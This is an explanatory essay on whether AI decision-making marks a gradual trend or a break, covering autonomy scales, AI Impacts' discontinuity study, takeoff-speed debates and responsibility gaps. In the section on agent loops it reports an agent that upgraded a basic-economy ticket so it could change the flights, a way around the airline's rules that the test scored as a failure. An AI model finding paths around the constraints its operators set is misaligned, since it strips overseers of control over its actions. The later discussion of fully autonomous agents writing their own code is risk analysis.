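# Automation and Autonomous Decision-Making in Everyday Systems: Gradual Trend or Discontinuity

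## What automation, autonomy and a discontinuity are

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do, and in many everyday systems that work includes making decisions. A thermostat decides when to fire the boiler, a scoring rule decides who gets a credit card, a driverless taxi decides when to pull out into traffic, and a software agent can book a trip or change a company's code. Machines have taken over more and more of these decisions. Some people who study this shift see a long, gradual trend, with the latest AI systems as its newest part, while others see a break after which experience with earlier machines is a poor guide. They disagree partly about facts, but much of the disagreement arises because "automation", "autonomy" and "discontinuity" each have several meanings in the literature, and the same change can look smooth under one meaning and abrupt under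 another.

### One loan, decided four ways

In the oldest arrangement for deciding on a small loan, a clerk reads the application, perhaps telephones the applicant's employer, and approves or refuses the loan.

The bank can replace the clerk with a fixed scoring rule that adds points for income and years at the same address, deducts points for missed payments, and grants a loan to everyone above the pass mark. The machine calculates the score and issues the decision. This is automation in the strict sense, in which a machine carries out a task by following steps its designers fixed in advance.

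The bank can instead train a statistical model on its past loans. Training finds which combinations of facts tend to precede a default, so nobody has to set the points by hand. The model recommends a decision and a clerk signs it. The signature is a form of review, which means that a person checks a decision before it takes effect, or can at least stop it in time.

Finally, the bank can hand the application to a software agent, an AI model that works towards a goal by repeatedly using tools, such as a web browser or a code runner, and acting on the results. The agent finds that the employer on the form does not match the tax record, looks the company up, writes to the applicant for a payslip, judges that somebody has edited it, and refuses the loan. Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses what to do, without a person deciding each step, in situations its designers did not list. The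 agent has a good deal of autonomy, because it chose these steps itself in a case its designers had not listed.

In these arrangements, a machine that predicts better does not always have more authority. The fixed rule predicts crudely but has complete authority, while the learned model predicts better but still needs a person's approval. It therefore helps to separate capability from delegation. Capability is what a system can do when tested, whether or not anyone lets it do so. Delegation is the set of decisions that people or organisations let it make. If a bank ran the agent in the background for a year, comparing its verdicts with the clerk's but acting on none of them, the agent would have high capability and no delegation.

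Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent", even among the companies that build agents. OpenAI describes them as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition requires that language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A program that files an insurance claim from start to finish along a fixed script arguably meets OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy as only one of five dimensions, along with interaction with an environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time.

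### The scales

Engineers were grading levels of automation long before anyone sold a software agent. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how a human operator and a computer might share control of the arms and sensors of a remote-controlled undersea vehicle. The tasks were simple. In one program that an MIT student was developing at about that time, a mechanical arm took a nut off a bolt by gripping it, turning it 180 degrees and pulling. If the resistance exceeded a set force, the arm went back and turned the nut again. The operator could take control at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

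The ladder has ten levels. In the wording that later became standard, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first. Afterwards, it always reports to the person at level 7, reports on request at level 8, and reports only when its own rules call for it at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

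Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later graded four functions separately instead of giving the whole system a single level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. With the bank's learned model, for example, the software pulls the applicant's credit file unasked and does all the analysis, but the clerk has the final say. Once the clerk has signed, the software pays out the money without further help. No single level describes this system, because automation is low for deciding and high for the other three functions.

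SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is the common reference for cars. This engineering association's standard runs from Level 0, no driving automation, to Level 5, full driving automation. An earlier edition (SAE International, 2016) sets out what changes between levels. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both and does a limited part of the watching, but the driver still has to look out for whatever might be in the road. From Level 3 upwards the system does all the steering, speed control and watching.

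The machine does the same amount of the driving at Levels 3, 4 and 5. The levels differ in what happens when it cannot continue and in where it works. At Level 3, a person must take over on request. A Level 4 vehicle brings itself to a safe stop but operates only within set conditions, such as one city district, and a Level 5 vehicle has no such limits. The standard excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel from the driving task. Even a perfect Level 5 car goes where its passenger sends it, so its autonomy is rather narrower than its position at the top of the scale suggests.

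*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper follows one request, a research report on the use of generative AI, through all five levels with the same model and tools. An operator plans the work while the agent suggests search terms and completes lines of code. A collaborator splits the tasks with the agent and can take over any of them at will. A consultant comments on the agent's plan and can pause the agent, but may have no way to take control. An approver hears from the agent only when it hits an obstacle or needs consent for an action. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

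The agent's abilities stay the same across the five versions because Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that a developer can make separately from capability. A developer can require a very able agent to ask before every step, or let a limited one run unattended. They also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it may do sums all day without supervision.

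In their proposed test for autonomy, the evaluator sets a pass mark, runs the agent on a task with no help, and then lets a user step in more each round until the agent passes. The agent's level is the one with the least help that suffices. The test therefore measures a capability, namely how little help the agent needs. This is not quite what their definition describes, because it can differ greatly from how much freedom the developer has given the agent. A system's deployment overhang is the gap between the autonomy it could handle and the autonomy it gets.

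### Why one axis is not enough

The meanings of these words have shifted. Feng and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean how far an agent works without its user, which in the loan example depended on delegation and review. Sheridan and Verplank's scale of "automation" measures much the same thing. Neither scale measures whether the machine follows a fixed rule or works out its own course of action.

Simmler and Frischknecht (2020), in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, classify systems on two axes, automation and technical autonomy. Automation describes how tasks are divided between person and machine, and has five levels: the machine offers options; acts once a person approves; acts unless a person vetoes; acts and then informs; acts without informing anyone. Technical autonomy describes how independently the machine does its part, and also has five levels. At level 1, a user can trace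 how the system gets from input to output, the same input always gives the same output, and the system can neither learn from experience nor widen its own input. At level 2 the system is no longer traceable, at level 3 it is also unpredictable, at level 4 it can also learn, and at level 5 it can also widen its own input, for instance by drawing on the internet or on other systems.

Their example of the self-driving car shows what the second axis adds. Two cars may both drive with no human help, which puts them both at the top of the automation axis. One always gives the same predefined response to the same information, while the other learns and exchanges data with other vehicles. The second car's behavior is much harder to predict or to explain afterwards, and a scale of driving levels does not measure this difference.

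Here are four ordinary devices placed on both axes. Only the calculator's level of technical autonomy comes from Simmler and Frischknecht; the other placements are based on their criteria.

| Device | Automation | Technical autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | 1: gives a result, and the person decides what to do with it | 1: same keys, same answer, every step traceable |
| Thermostat | 5: switches the boiler on and off without telling anyone | 1: one fixed rule about temperature |
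| Spam filter that learns from its user | 5: moves messages without asking or telling | 4: changes its behaviour as the user marks messages |
| Shopping agent that asks before it pays | 2: acts once the user approves | 5: gathers its own information from the web, with results that vary |

The thermostat and the shopping agent are in opposite corners. A scale that measures only how much a machine does without a person would rank the thermostat far above the agent, but that is unlikely to be what worries people about autonomous machines.

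The table ranks the shopping agent a little too high, though. Many such agents run on a model whose parameters stay the same from one task to the next, so they are open but cannot learn, and the taxonomy has no level for that combination. Four yes-or-no questions have sixteen possible combinations of answers, and the scale has levels for only five. Simmler and Frischknecht say that the yes-or-no form is a simplification for practical use.

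### What a numbered scale cannot show

If the bank lets its system lend without the clerk's signature or a report to anyone, the system moves from level 2 to level 5 on Simmler and Frischknecht's automation axis, from 5 to 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, and from 4 to 5 on the scale of user roles. The rise is three, five or one depending on the scale, and none of these numbers measures how abrupt the change is, because levels are ranks and don't give the distance between them. Simmler and Frischknecht treat the number of levels as a question of precision and usability, and care more that both automation and autonomy come in degrees.

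Dividing automation into levels makes a smooth improvement look like a series of jumps, and it can also hide a very large change within one level. A driver-assistance system might go from needing the driver to intervene every five miles to every five thousand and still be at Level 2, as long as the driver had the duty to watch the road. If the manufacturer then took over that duty, the level would go up overnight, perhaps with no significant technical change.

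SAE's levels do not imply an order in which products must reach the market, and SAE International (2021) put "descriptive and informative rather than normative" first among the standard's guiding principles. Readers interpret the numbers as a path of progress. Finding out whether that progress has a discontinuity requires a quantity with units and a record of it over time.

### Measuring a break

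The most explicit measure of a discontinuity comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), a study by the research group AI Impacts that searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what the earlier trend would suggest, and measures its size by how many years earlier than expected the new value arrived.

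The group's own worked example goes like this. A metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. Now a new development takes it to 800. The rise is 200 units, which at the old rate is 100 years of progress. It took 5 years, so 95 years' worth came early, and the discontinuity is 95 years. In general, if the metric goes from x₁ at time t₁ to x₂ at time t₂, and r is the earlier rate of progress per year,

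size in years = (x₂ − x₁) / r − (t₂ − t₁).

Measuring jumps in years makes it possible to compare different technologies, such as bridges and explosives. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It also assesses whether the jump is robust, meaning that the earlier trend was regular enough for the new point to lie clearly outside any plausible continuation. The group acknowledges that this assessment is subjective.

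The size of a discontinuity depends on r, the earlier rate of growth. In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, this rate is generally an average, either linear (so many units a year) or exponential (so many per cent a year), and the choice changes the result. If the metric had been growing by a third of one per cent a year, which at 600 also comes to 2 units, exponential growth would need about 86 years to get from 600 to 800, and the discontinuity would shrink from 95 years to 81. A different curve can often remove a discontinuity altogether. AI Impacts counted eleven discontinuities in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships against linear or exponential trends, but noted that a hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate itself keeps rising, can account for all of them.

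In a change of slope, the rate of progress changes and stays changed, but the level does not jump. For example, land speed records contain no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress when measured against a single linear trend, but soon after the first jet-propelled car, the rate of increase went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year. A jump and a change of slope can also happen together. When a new ceramic superconductor appeared in 1987, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts jumped by 140 years' worth of progress, and the yearly gain rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin.

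With few measurements it can be impossible to tell a single jump from a change of slope. If the metric at 600 doesn't jump, but its pace changes from 2 units a year to 40 and stays there, it will stand at 800 after five years. Somebody who measures only then will report a 95-year discontinuity, as in the original example. Somebody who measures every year will find 640 after the first year, a discontinuity of 19 years, and then nothing unusual if they accept the new pace as the trend. The difference matters for plans based on the old rate. After a single jump that rate may well return, and the plans need only one correction, but after a change of slope they get more wrong every year.

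### Three quantities, three possible shapes

A discontinuity is defined relative to a metric. Nuclear weapons produced a jump in the energy released per weight of explosive equal to roughly seven thousand years of progress at the previous rate, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in energy per unit of cost. Asking whether the automation of everyday decisions is discontinuous therefore requires specifying a metric. At least three are relevant: what machines can do, what people let them decide, and what happens when they are wrong. Each may change gradually or abruptly, regardless of how the others change.

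A gradual improvement in a model can lead to an abrupt change in its effects, as the loan example shows. Suppose a bank handles 10,000 applications a year and its model misjudges 5 per cent of them, an error rate that falls by half a percentage point every year. A clerk reviews each decision and catches three out of four mistakes. The bank has decided to stop the review when the error rate reaches 3 per cent. That figure is a threshold, a value of one quantity at which another changes abruptly. In the third year of improvement, the model makes 350 mistakes and about 88 get past the clerk. In the fourth year it makes 300, and all of them take effect because the clerk no longer reviews the decisions.

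Capability follows a straight line over time. Delegation, the share of loans that no person reviews, stays at zero for years and then jumps to 100%. The number of wrong decisions that reach a customer falls, more than triples in the same year that the model reaches its best performance so far, and then falls again. The development can therefore be correctly described as gradual based on the error rate alone, or as abrupt based on complaints alone.

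Delegation can also leave the size of a jump undefined. AI Impacts calculates that size in years by dividing by the earlier rate of progress, which is zero for a bank that has never let a machine lend without review. Researchers can still describe such a change by its date and the share of decisions it covers, but they cannot rank it against the jumps in AI Impacts' collection.

A discontinuity in capability can also occur without a change in autonomy. A much better model may arrive within a single year while the law still requires a human signature on every loan. The share of unreviewed loans then stays at zero, and customers may notice only that the clerk disagrees with the machine less often.

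## The case for a gradual trend

People who see today's AI systems as the newest part of an old trend usually argue from the history of automatic devices, the rarity of sudden jumps in technology, or how slowly organisations change how they work. These arguments support different conclusions, so a reader can accept one and reject the others. The first is about which decisions people keep, the second is mostly about capability, and the third is about delegation.

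### Each device took over one more decision

In June 1914 the American inventor Lawrence Sperry flew past the judges of a safety competition near Paris with both hands in the air, while his mechanic climbed out onto a wing. Gyroscopes sensed each tilt of the aircraft and moved the controls to cancel it. This automated the small corrections that pilots had made to keep an aircraft level, but the pilot still chose the course and when to land.

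Heating had gone through a similar change a generation earlier. In 1883 Warren Johnson, a Wisconsin teacher, patented an electric thermostat that only rang a bell in the basement so the janitor knew to adjust the heat. Albert Butz's 1886 regulator opened and closed the furnace's air supply itself. The janitor no longer decided when the fire needed more air, though people still chose the temperature.

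Later systems took over judgements about people and text. Fair, Isaac and Company sold its first credit-scoring system in 1958. A scorecard then weighed an applicant's income, debts and history in place of the loan officer, though the lender still set the pass mark. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham's essay "A Plan for Spam" popularised email filters that learn which words are suspicious from messages the user has already sorted, and then decide which new messages the user sees.

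OpenAI's Operator, a software agent released in January 2025, could take a goal such as ordering the week's groceries and choose which pages to open and what to click. It returned control of the browser to the user for passwords and payment details, so the user still set the goal and controlled the purchase. On the gradual view, Operator followed the same pattern as the autopilot and the scorecard, in which the machine took over one decision and a person still made the more general one.

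David Mindell, an engineer and historian of technology at MIT, argues in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) that no machine is fully autonomous. He draws on undersea vehicles, airliners, military drones and spacecraft. A robot that spends hours out of contact on the seabed still follows a plan and stays within limits that people set, and people wait for its data. In his view, "full" autonomy moves human decisions to design and supervision. On this account, an engineer who sets how large a gap in traffic a driverless taxi needs before it pulls out is making a driver's decision months in advance for a whole fleet.

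Mindell only partly supports the gradual view, since he also rejects the idea that machines progress naturally from human control towards full autonomy. His argument also has a weakness, because moving a decision can change it a good deal. A clerk who refuses a loan has read the application. An analyst who sets a pass mark refuses thousands of people without seeing any of them, and the designer of a software agent may not have imagined the situation in which it refuses somebody. All three people decided in some sense, but in a weaker sense each time. Since every machine has a designer, Mindell's observation would be true even of a machine that nobody could stop, so we can't use it to judge whether a new system resembles the old ones in the ways that matter for safety.

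The sequence of devices has a similar problem. Spam filters draw very little on the design of gyroscopes, so the devices are linked more by resemblance than by descent. Someone who chooses the examples in hindsight can make almost any history look like a series of even steps.

### Jumps of a century are rare

AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt change by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching the web for images of steep graphs. For each suggestion, it looked for a quantity with a usable record, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day. It set many aside for lack of data, which left 38 trends in about 21 areas. It measured the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate.

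Sixty-three events put some trend at least ten years ahead of schedule. Only ten produced a jump of more than a century that clearly departed from a regular trend. These range from the Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC, to the superconductor of 1987, and four involve how fast a message, passenger or weapon could cross the Atlantic.

Neither of the two AI trends in the collection contains a jump of ten years or more. The Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings of the best chess program rose steadily between 1984 and 2018, and the largest jump, in 2008, was only four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-labelling contest in 2012 and helped start the boom in deep learning, was also only a few years ahead. But the contest had just two earlier years of results, so there was hardly a trend to compare it with.

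Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contain at least one large and robust jump. AI Impacts regards its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar trends, because the researchers looked for trends in which people remembered an abrupt change. A trend picked at random should therefore be less likely to contain a jump. The bound is loose partly because the researchers followed some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it.

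The result also depends on what counts as "robust". AI Impacts found 39 jumps of more than a century, but labeled only 14 of them, from the ten events, as robust. One researcher decided which jumps qualified. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) describes rejecting the pyramid at Meidum, which came soon after Djoser's and also stood far above the old trend. She excluded it because it was unclear what the trend should be after Djoser.

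That rule is reasonable if the question is whether a forecaster should have been surprised. But it tends to exclude jumps that closely follow one another, and jumps in fields with irregular progress, where jumps are most common. All ten trends that looked sometimes linear and sometimes exponential had at least one jump of ten years or more, and the twenty that kept a consistent shape were about half as likely to have one. If the label is dropped and the threshold is lowered from a hundred years to ten, 20 of the 38 trends contain a jump. Grace concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

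The study also produced a rate of about one large, robust jump per trend per thousand years. Applying this rate to AI would be a mistake because some of the records reach back thousands of years, and most of the jumps happened after 1800.

### A slightly worse version usually comes first

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect few sudden jumps in AI's effects. Before anybody builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, because that is easier. That system would already change the world almost as much, so AI's effects should be fairly large before they become very large.

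Christiano made this view testable by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A doubling now takes about 25 years, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so even Christiano's gradual view expects growth several times faster than today's. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

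Humans are an obvious counterexample to gradual progress, because their brains are similar to those of chimpanzees but their technology is far more advanced. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, and that abilities can improve suddenly when nothing is selecting for them. People who build AI are trying to make it useful, so its usefulness should improve more gradually.

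AI Impacts' data fit this reply quite well. The researchers separated product features, such as the size of a ship, from measures of performance, which are closer to the product's purpose, such as the cotton one worker can clean in a day. Sixteen trends in product features had 73 jumps of ten years or more in total, while six trends in performance had two, both smaller than a century. Six trends are very few, however, and Grace lists as an open question whether more effort on a metric makes jumps in it less likely.

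Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden break, went through the essay line by line in a written discussion with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepts that a slightly worse version of a system nearly always exists, but denies that a system with 95 per cent of the technology must have even 10 per cent of the effect. His example is AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. He argues that it added only a little to existing techniques and still broke the trend in how well machines played Go.

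According to Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, AI Impacts' list of research projects described Go as a particularly important case to check. But AI Impacts' published case studies do not include Go, the game that Yudkowsky relies on. The group's evidence on AI therefore consists of one long smooth trend in chess and one very short one in image recognition.

### Smoothness depends on the metric

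Yudkowsky also remarks that some step in any process will be "continuous on some level". This is a serious problem for the gradual case, because a person who chooses the metric after the event can nearly always find one that rose smoothly. A graph in Alexander's summary is a good example, although he uses it to support Christiano. It shows British economic output over the centuries, which looks like a smooth exponential, and Alexander asks, "Industrial Revolution? What Industrial Revolution?" But if a metric rises smoothly through the Industrial Revolution, it is weak evidence about whether weavers' lives changed abruptly, and a comparable upheaval could occur during another smooth stretch.

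Penicillin shows how this can happen with a much narrower metric. AI Impacts expected to find that it had caused a jump in progress against syphilis, but found none. American deaths from the disease fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use, and the drug doesn't seem to have been much more effective than its predecessor in patients who took it. But it was far less unpleasant to take, so patients were more likely to get treated. Measuring only effectiveness would have missed this main improvement. A software agent could likewise score about the same as the previous one on a test of ability but be so much easier to use that people give it far more to do.

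The choice of metric can also create a jump. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead of the trend for sending a 140-character message. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, and at that speed a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

AI Impacts tried to limit this freedom by excluding metrics that someone could contrive to show a jump, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street around the time her household found the cheapest shop. That was a sensible precaution. However, none of the 38 trends counts how many decisions people hand to machines or how many go unreviewed, which matters most for everyday automation. The study is decent evidence that capability seldom jumps by a century's worth of progress, but the case for a gradual trend in delegation has to rely on how organisations behave.

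### Organisations change slowly

Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and it took roughly another two decades for them to supply half. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990).

A steam-powered factory had a large engine that turned long shafts, with belts running from the shafts to the machines. Many owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which gained them little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because the owner could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up a lighter, single-story building, and stop one machine without stopping the whole row. But this required a new factory, and owners were reluctant to scrap an old one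 that still made money.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make a similar case about AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word does not mean minor. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

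According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, they divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. A better language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and persuading many law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. In the loan example, the model might improve overnight, but someone would still have to build a lending product around it, and the bank would have to rewrite its procedures, satisfy its regulator and decide who is responsible for a wrongful refusal.

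A sudden improvement in a model is therefore compatible with their view, and a disappointing model is only weak evidence for it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that readers who accepted the thesis because of the weak reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 might have misunderstood it.

*At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's index of their essays, summarises one from May 2025 as arguing that "no capability threshold" will lead to sudden impacts. By 2026 the claim had acquired an explicit condition. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless and until some discontinuity arrives, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He said people should take this possibility seriously. He also expected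 the jobs of the future to be radically different, but maintained that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, an interview in Persuasion the same year, he still expected the larger effects to take "decades, not months or years".

With that condition, the thesis describes what to expect if no break occurs, but another argument is needed to show that none will. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic who writes as oliviahelens identifies a related gap. She grants that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that it does not follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Electric motors and steam engines both spread gradually, but that does not mean they work in the same way.

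The comparison with factories is also weakest for software agents. The owner of a steam-powered mill had to put up a new building, whereas an office that already works through browsers and email can give an agent the same login as a clerk. Defenders of the gradual view can answer that, in David's history, the easy substitution brought little gain, and that a bank that only replaces a clerk with an agent has likewise kept its old way of working. This plausibly explains why productivity lags, but it is less reassuring about safety, because the agent can make wrong decisions from its first day even if the bank gains little from it.

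David's history is also not entirely gradual. After about four decades of slow adoption, productivity growth in American manufacturing rose sharply in the 1920s, which is a change of slope in the terms used for AI Impacts' trends. David attributed roughly half of the acceleration to electric motors.

The choice of metric matters for adoption figures too, because they usually combine many organisations. Suppose a country has 1,000 banks of equal size, and each year for twenty years 50 of them stop having clerks review loans. The national share of unreviewed loans rises by a steady five percentage points a year, which looks as gradual as any change in David's history. At each bank, however, the share goes from zero to 100 per cent in a single day.

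## The case for a discontinuity

People who expect a discontinuity expect different kinds. Some point to the way software agents work, others to the difficulty of blaming anyone for what a learning machine does, and others to the amount of control people give up when they hand a machine a whole goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky focuses on what happens once machines become good enough at solving problems in general. These arguments rest on different premises, so each needs its own reply.

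### A model in a loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It can explain how to change a flight but cannot change the booking. Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that a software agent differs in kind from such a model. They surveyed eleven legal and policy frameworks for AI and object to those, such as the EU AI Act, that refer to "varying levels of autonomy".

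Osmond and Jego start from the premise that a model which runs once affects nothing beyond its own text, even if nobody is watching it. The same model can act on the world if a programmer puts it in a loop, where another program carries out the model's instructions, returns the results and prompts it for the next instruction. They conclude that autonomy comes from a change in the software's structure, so no sliding scale can measure it.

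A customer-service test shows how the loop works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, had language models act as airline agents while another model played the customer. The agent had thirteen tools for reading and changing the airline's records. In one logged run, a customer wanted to fly from New York to Seattle on 20 May:

1. The program gave the model the airline's rules, a description of each tool and the customer's message. The model produced a question, so the program passed it to the customer.
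2. After a few answers, the model produced the name of a tool and the customer's ID. The program recognised this as an instruction, looked up the profile and added it to the text the model would read next. The profile included a $250 travel certificate.
3. The model requested a search for direct flights. The program found two, leaving at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m., but the customer did not want to leave before 11.
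4. The model switched to a different tool, which searches for flights with one stop, and the program returned several routes through Atlanta.
5. The run ended with a seat on a 7 p.m. flight and its connection for $255, of which the certificate covered $250 and a credit card the rest.

The program did not fix the order of these steps. Each choice depended on the previous result, and the loop ended when the customer had nothing more to ask. Such a loop can run much longer; according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before returning to the user.

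The obvious reply is that a loop alone can't mark a discontinuity, because devices have used loops for more than two thousand years. A thermostat works in a loop when it measures the temperature, switches the boiler on or off, and measures again. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, mention a much older example, the water clock of Ktesibios of Alexandria from about 250 BC, which had a regulator that kept the flow constant.

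Osmond and Jego could answer that the agent chooses its own steps, while the thermostat follows steps its designer chose. This seems right, because a thermostat's designer can write down what it will do at every temperature, but nobody could write a similar list for the airline agent. Its thirteen tools allow over 370,000 different sequences of five calls, even before counting the different names and dates each call could include.

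In a later version of the same test, for example, a customer wanted to change the flights on a basic economy ticket, which the airline's rules did not allow. The designers expected the agent to refuse. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the model found that the rules let any passenger change cabin and let passengers in the higher cabins change flights. It upgraded the ticket and then changed the flights, which the test scored as a failure.

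This account comes from the product's developer, Anthropic, which presents the episode as creative help for a customer but acknowledges that in other settings a clever path around a constraint could count as gaming the rules. Either way, the agent does something that the people who wrote its rules and tools had not listed, which a thermostat never does.

Open-ended choice therefore matters, but its importance weakens the claim that the loop itself is the discontinuity. In 2024 GPT-4o ran in much the same kind of loop and completed only about 35 per cent of the airline tasks. The loop lets a model act, but how far its actions go beyond what the designers foresaw also depends on the model's capability, which can improve gradually.

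Osmond and Jego also describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and its execution. But an airline could require confirmation for every tool call, only for payments, or never, which looks like a scale. They also use levels when they warn that regulators who reserve the word "agentic" for "Level 4 or 5 systems" would let Level 3 agents escape regulation.

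Their practical point holds despite these objections. A small, old model that can change a live database may do far more damage than a very advanced one that only answers questions. Rules based on how advanced a model is will not account for this.

### Harm with nobody to blame

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines break the usual link between harm and blame. His argument goes roughly as follows:

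- It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
- A machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
- Society will keep using these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
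- There will therefore be more and more harms for which nobody can fairly take the blame.

An operator who uses an ordinary machine as its manual describes is responsible for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does not work as described. In Matthias's example, people who burn down their house while using a candle properly are responsible themselves, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

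Matthias then imagines an office tower whose lifts learn from the movements of the people inside. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Because the lifts learn by trial and error, some errors are inevitable. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but could not have predicted this wait. Matthias adds that a statistical guarantee, such as 97 per cent of lifts running close to their best performance, doesn't settle who is responsible for one bad wait.

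Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, divides philosophers into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept that they exist but see little reason for concern, and those who think they are a real problem.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) rejects the assumption that technology creates a responsibility gap. Kiener (2025) argues that the real difficulty is an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the harm. In the lift case, they could include the company that sold a system that experiments on its passengers, the manager who installed it, and the engineer who could have set a maximum wait of ten minutes but didn't.

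This seems the best reply, because it does not require anyone to have predicted the particular error. If someone lets an untrained dog run loose in a playground, people will blame the owner without believing that he knew which child it would bite. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without adequate warnings, but he treats this as a separate point and doubts that a safe alternative would always have been available.

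Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that responsibility gaps exist but welcomes some of them. When every option seriously wrongs somebody, as when two patients need the last hospital bed, letting a machine choose may spare a person a terrible burden. Danaher does not dispute that there is a discontinuity, only whether it is bad.

The responsibility gap may also be older than learning machines. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, connect the dispute to long-standing disagreements about what responsibility is. One of Matthias's own examples supports their case. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame and society bears the loss, even though the vehicle is not a learning machine. Learning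 machines might therefore make such cases more common without being the first to produce them.

Others try to prevent gaps through design. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe "meaningful human control", which requires that people understand how a system decides and can correct it, so that responsibility can still be traced to a person. A bank could arrange this for loans. Matthias had already described cases where it would be much harder because the machine has better information than its supervisor or acts too fast. One example is a computer that controls sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building.

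His premise about learning does not quite fit today's agents, many of which run on models that do not learn in use. Osmond and Jego point out that an agent's apparent memory is only stored text that the program adds to the model's input. The agent that upgraded the ticket had not rewritten its own rules, yet the test's designers failed to anticipate what it would do. The argument therefore does not depend on learning in use, as long as a trained model's behaviour in a new situation is hard enough to predict.

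### A line at the top of the scale

Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, accept that autonomy is a sliding scale, which they divide into five levels. The airline examples below are only illustrations.

| Level | What the model determines | At an airline |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarises a complaint |
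| Router | Which ready-made path the program follows | Sends a message to refunds or rebooking |
| Tool call | Which tool runs, and with what details | Searches for flights on 20 May |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Finds and books a new flight |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes its own program for changing the airline's records |

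Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people rise as people give up control, and that developers lose a specific safeguard at the highest level of autonomy. At the four lower levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block communication with outsiders. At the highest level, the agent writes and runs its own code, and could create security breaches that the developers had not foreseen. They examined fourteen values, including privacy, accuracy and safety, and found many foreseeable harms from full autonomy but no clear benefit. They conclude that developers should build only systems over which people keep some control.

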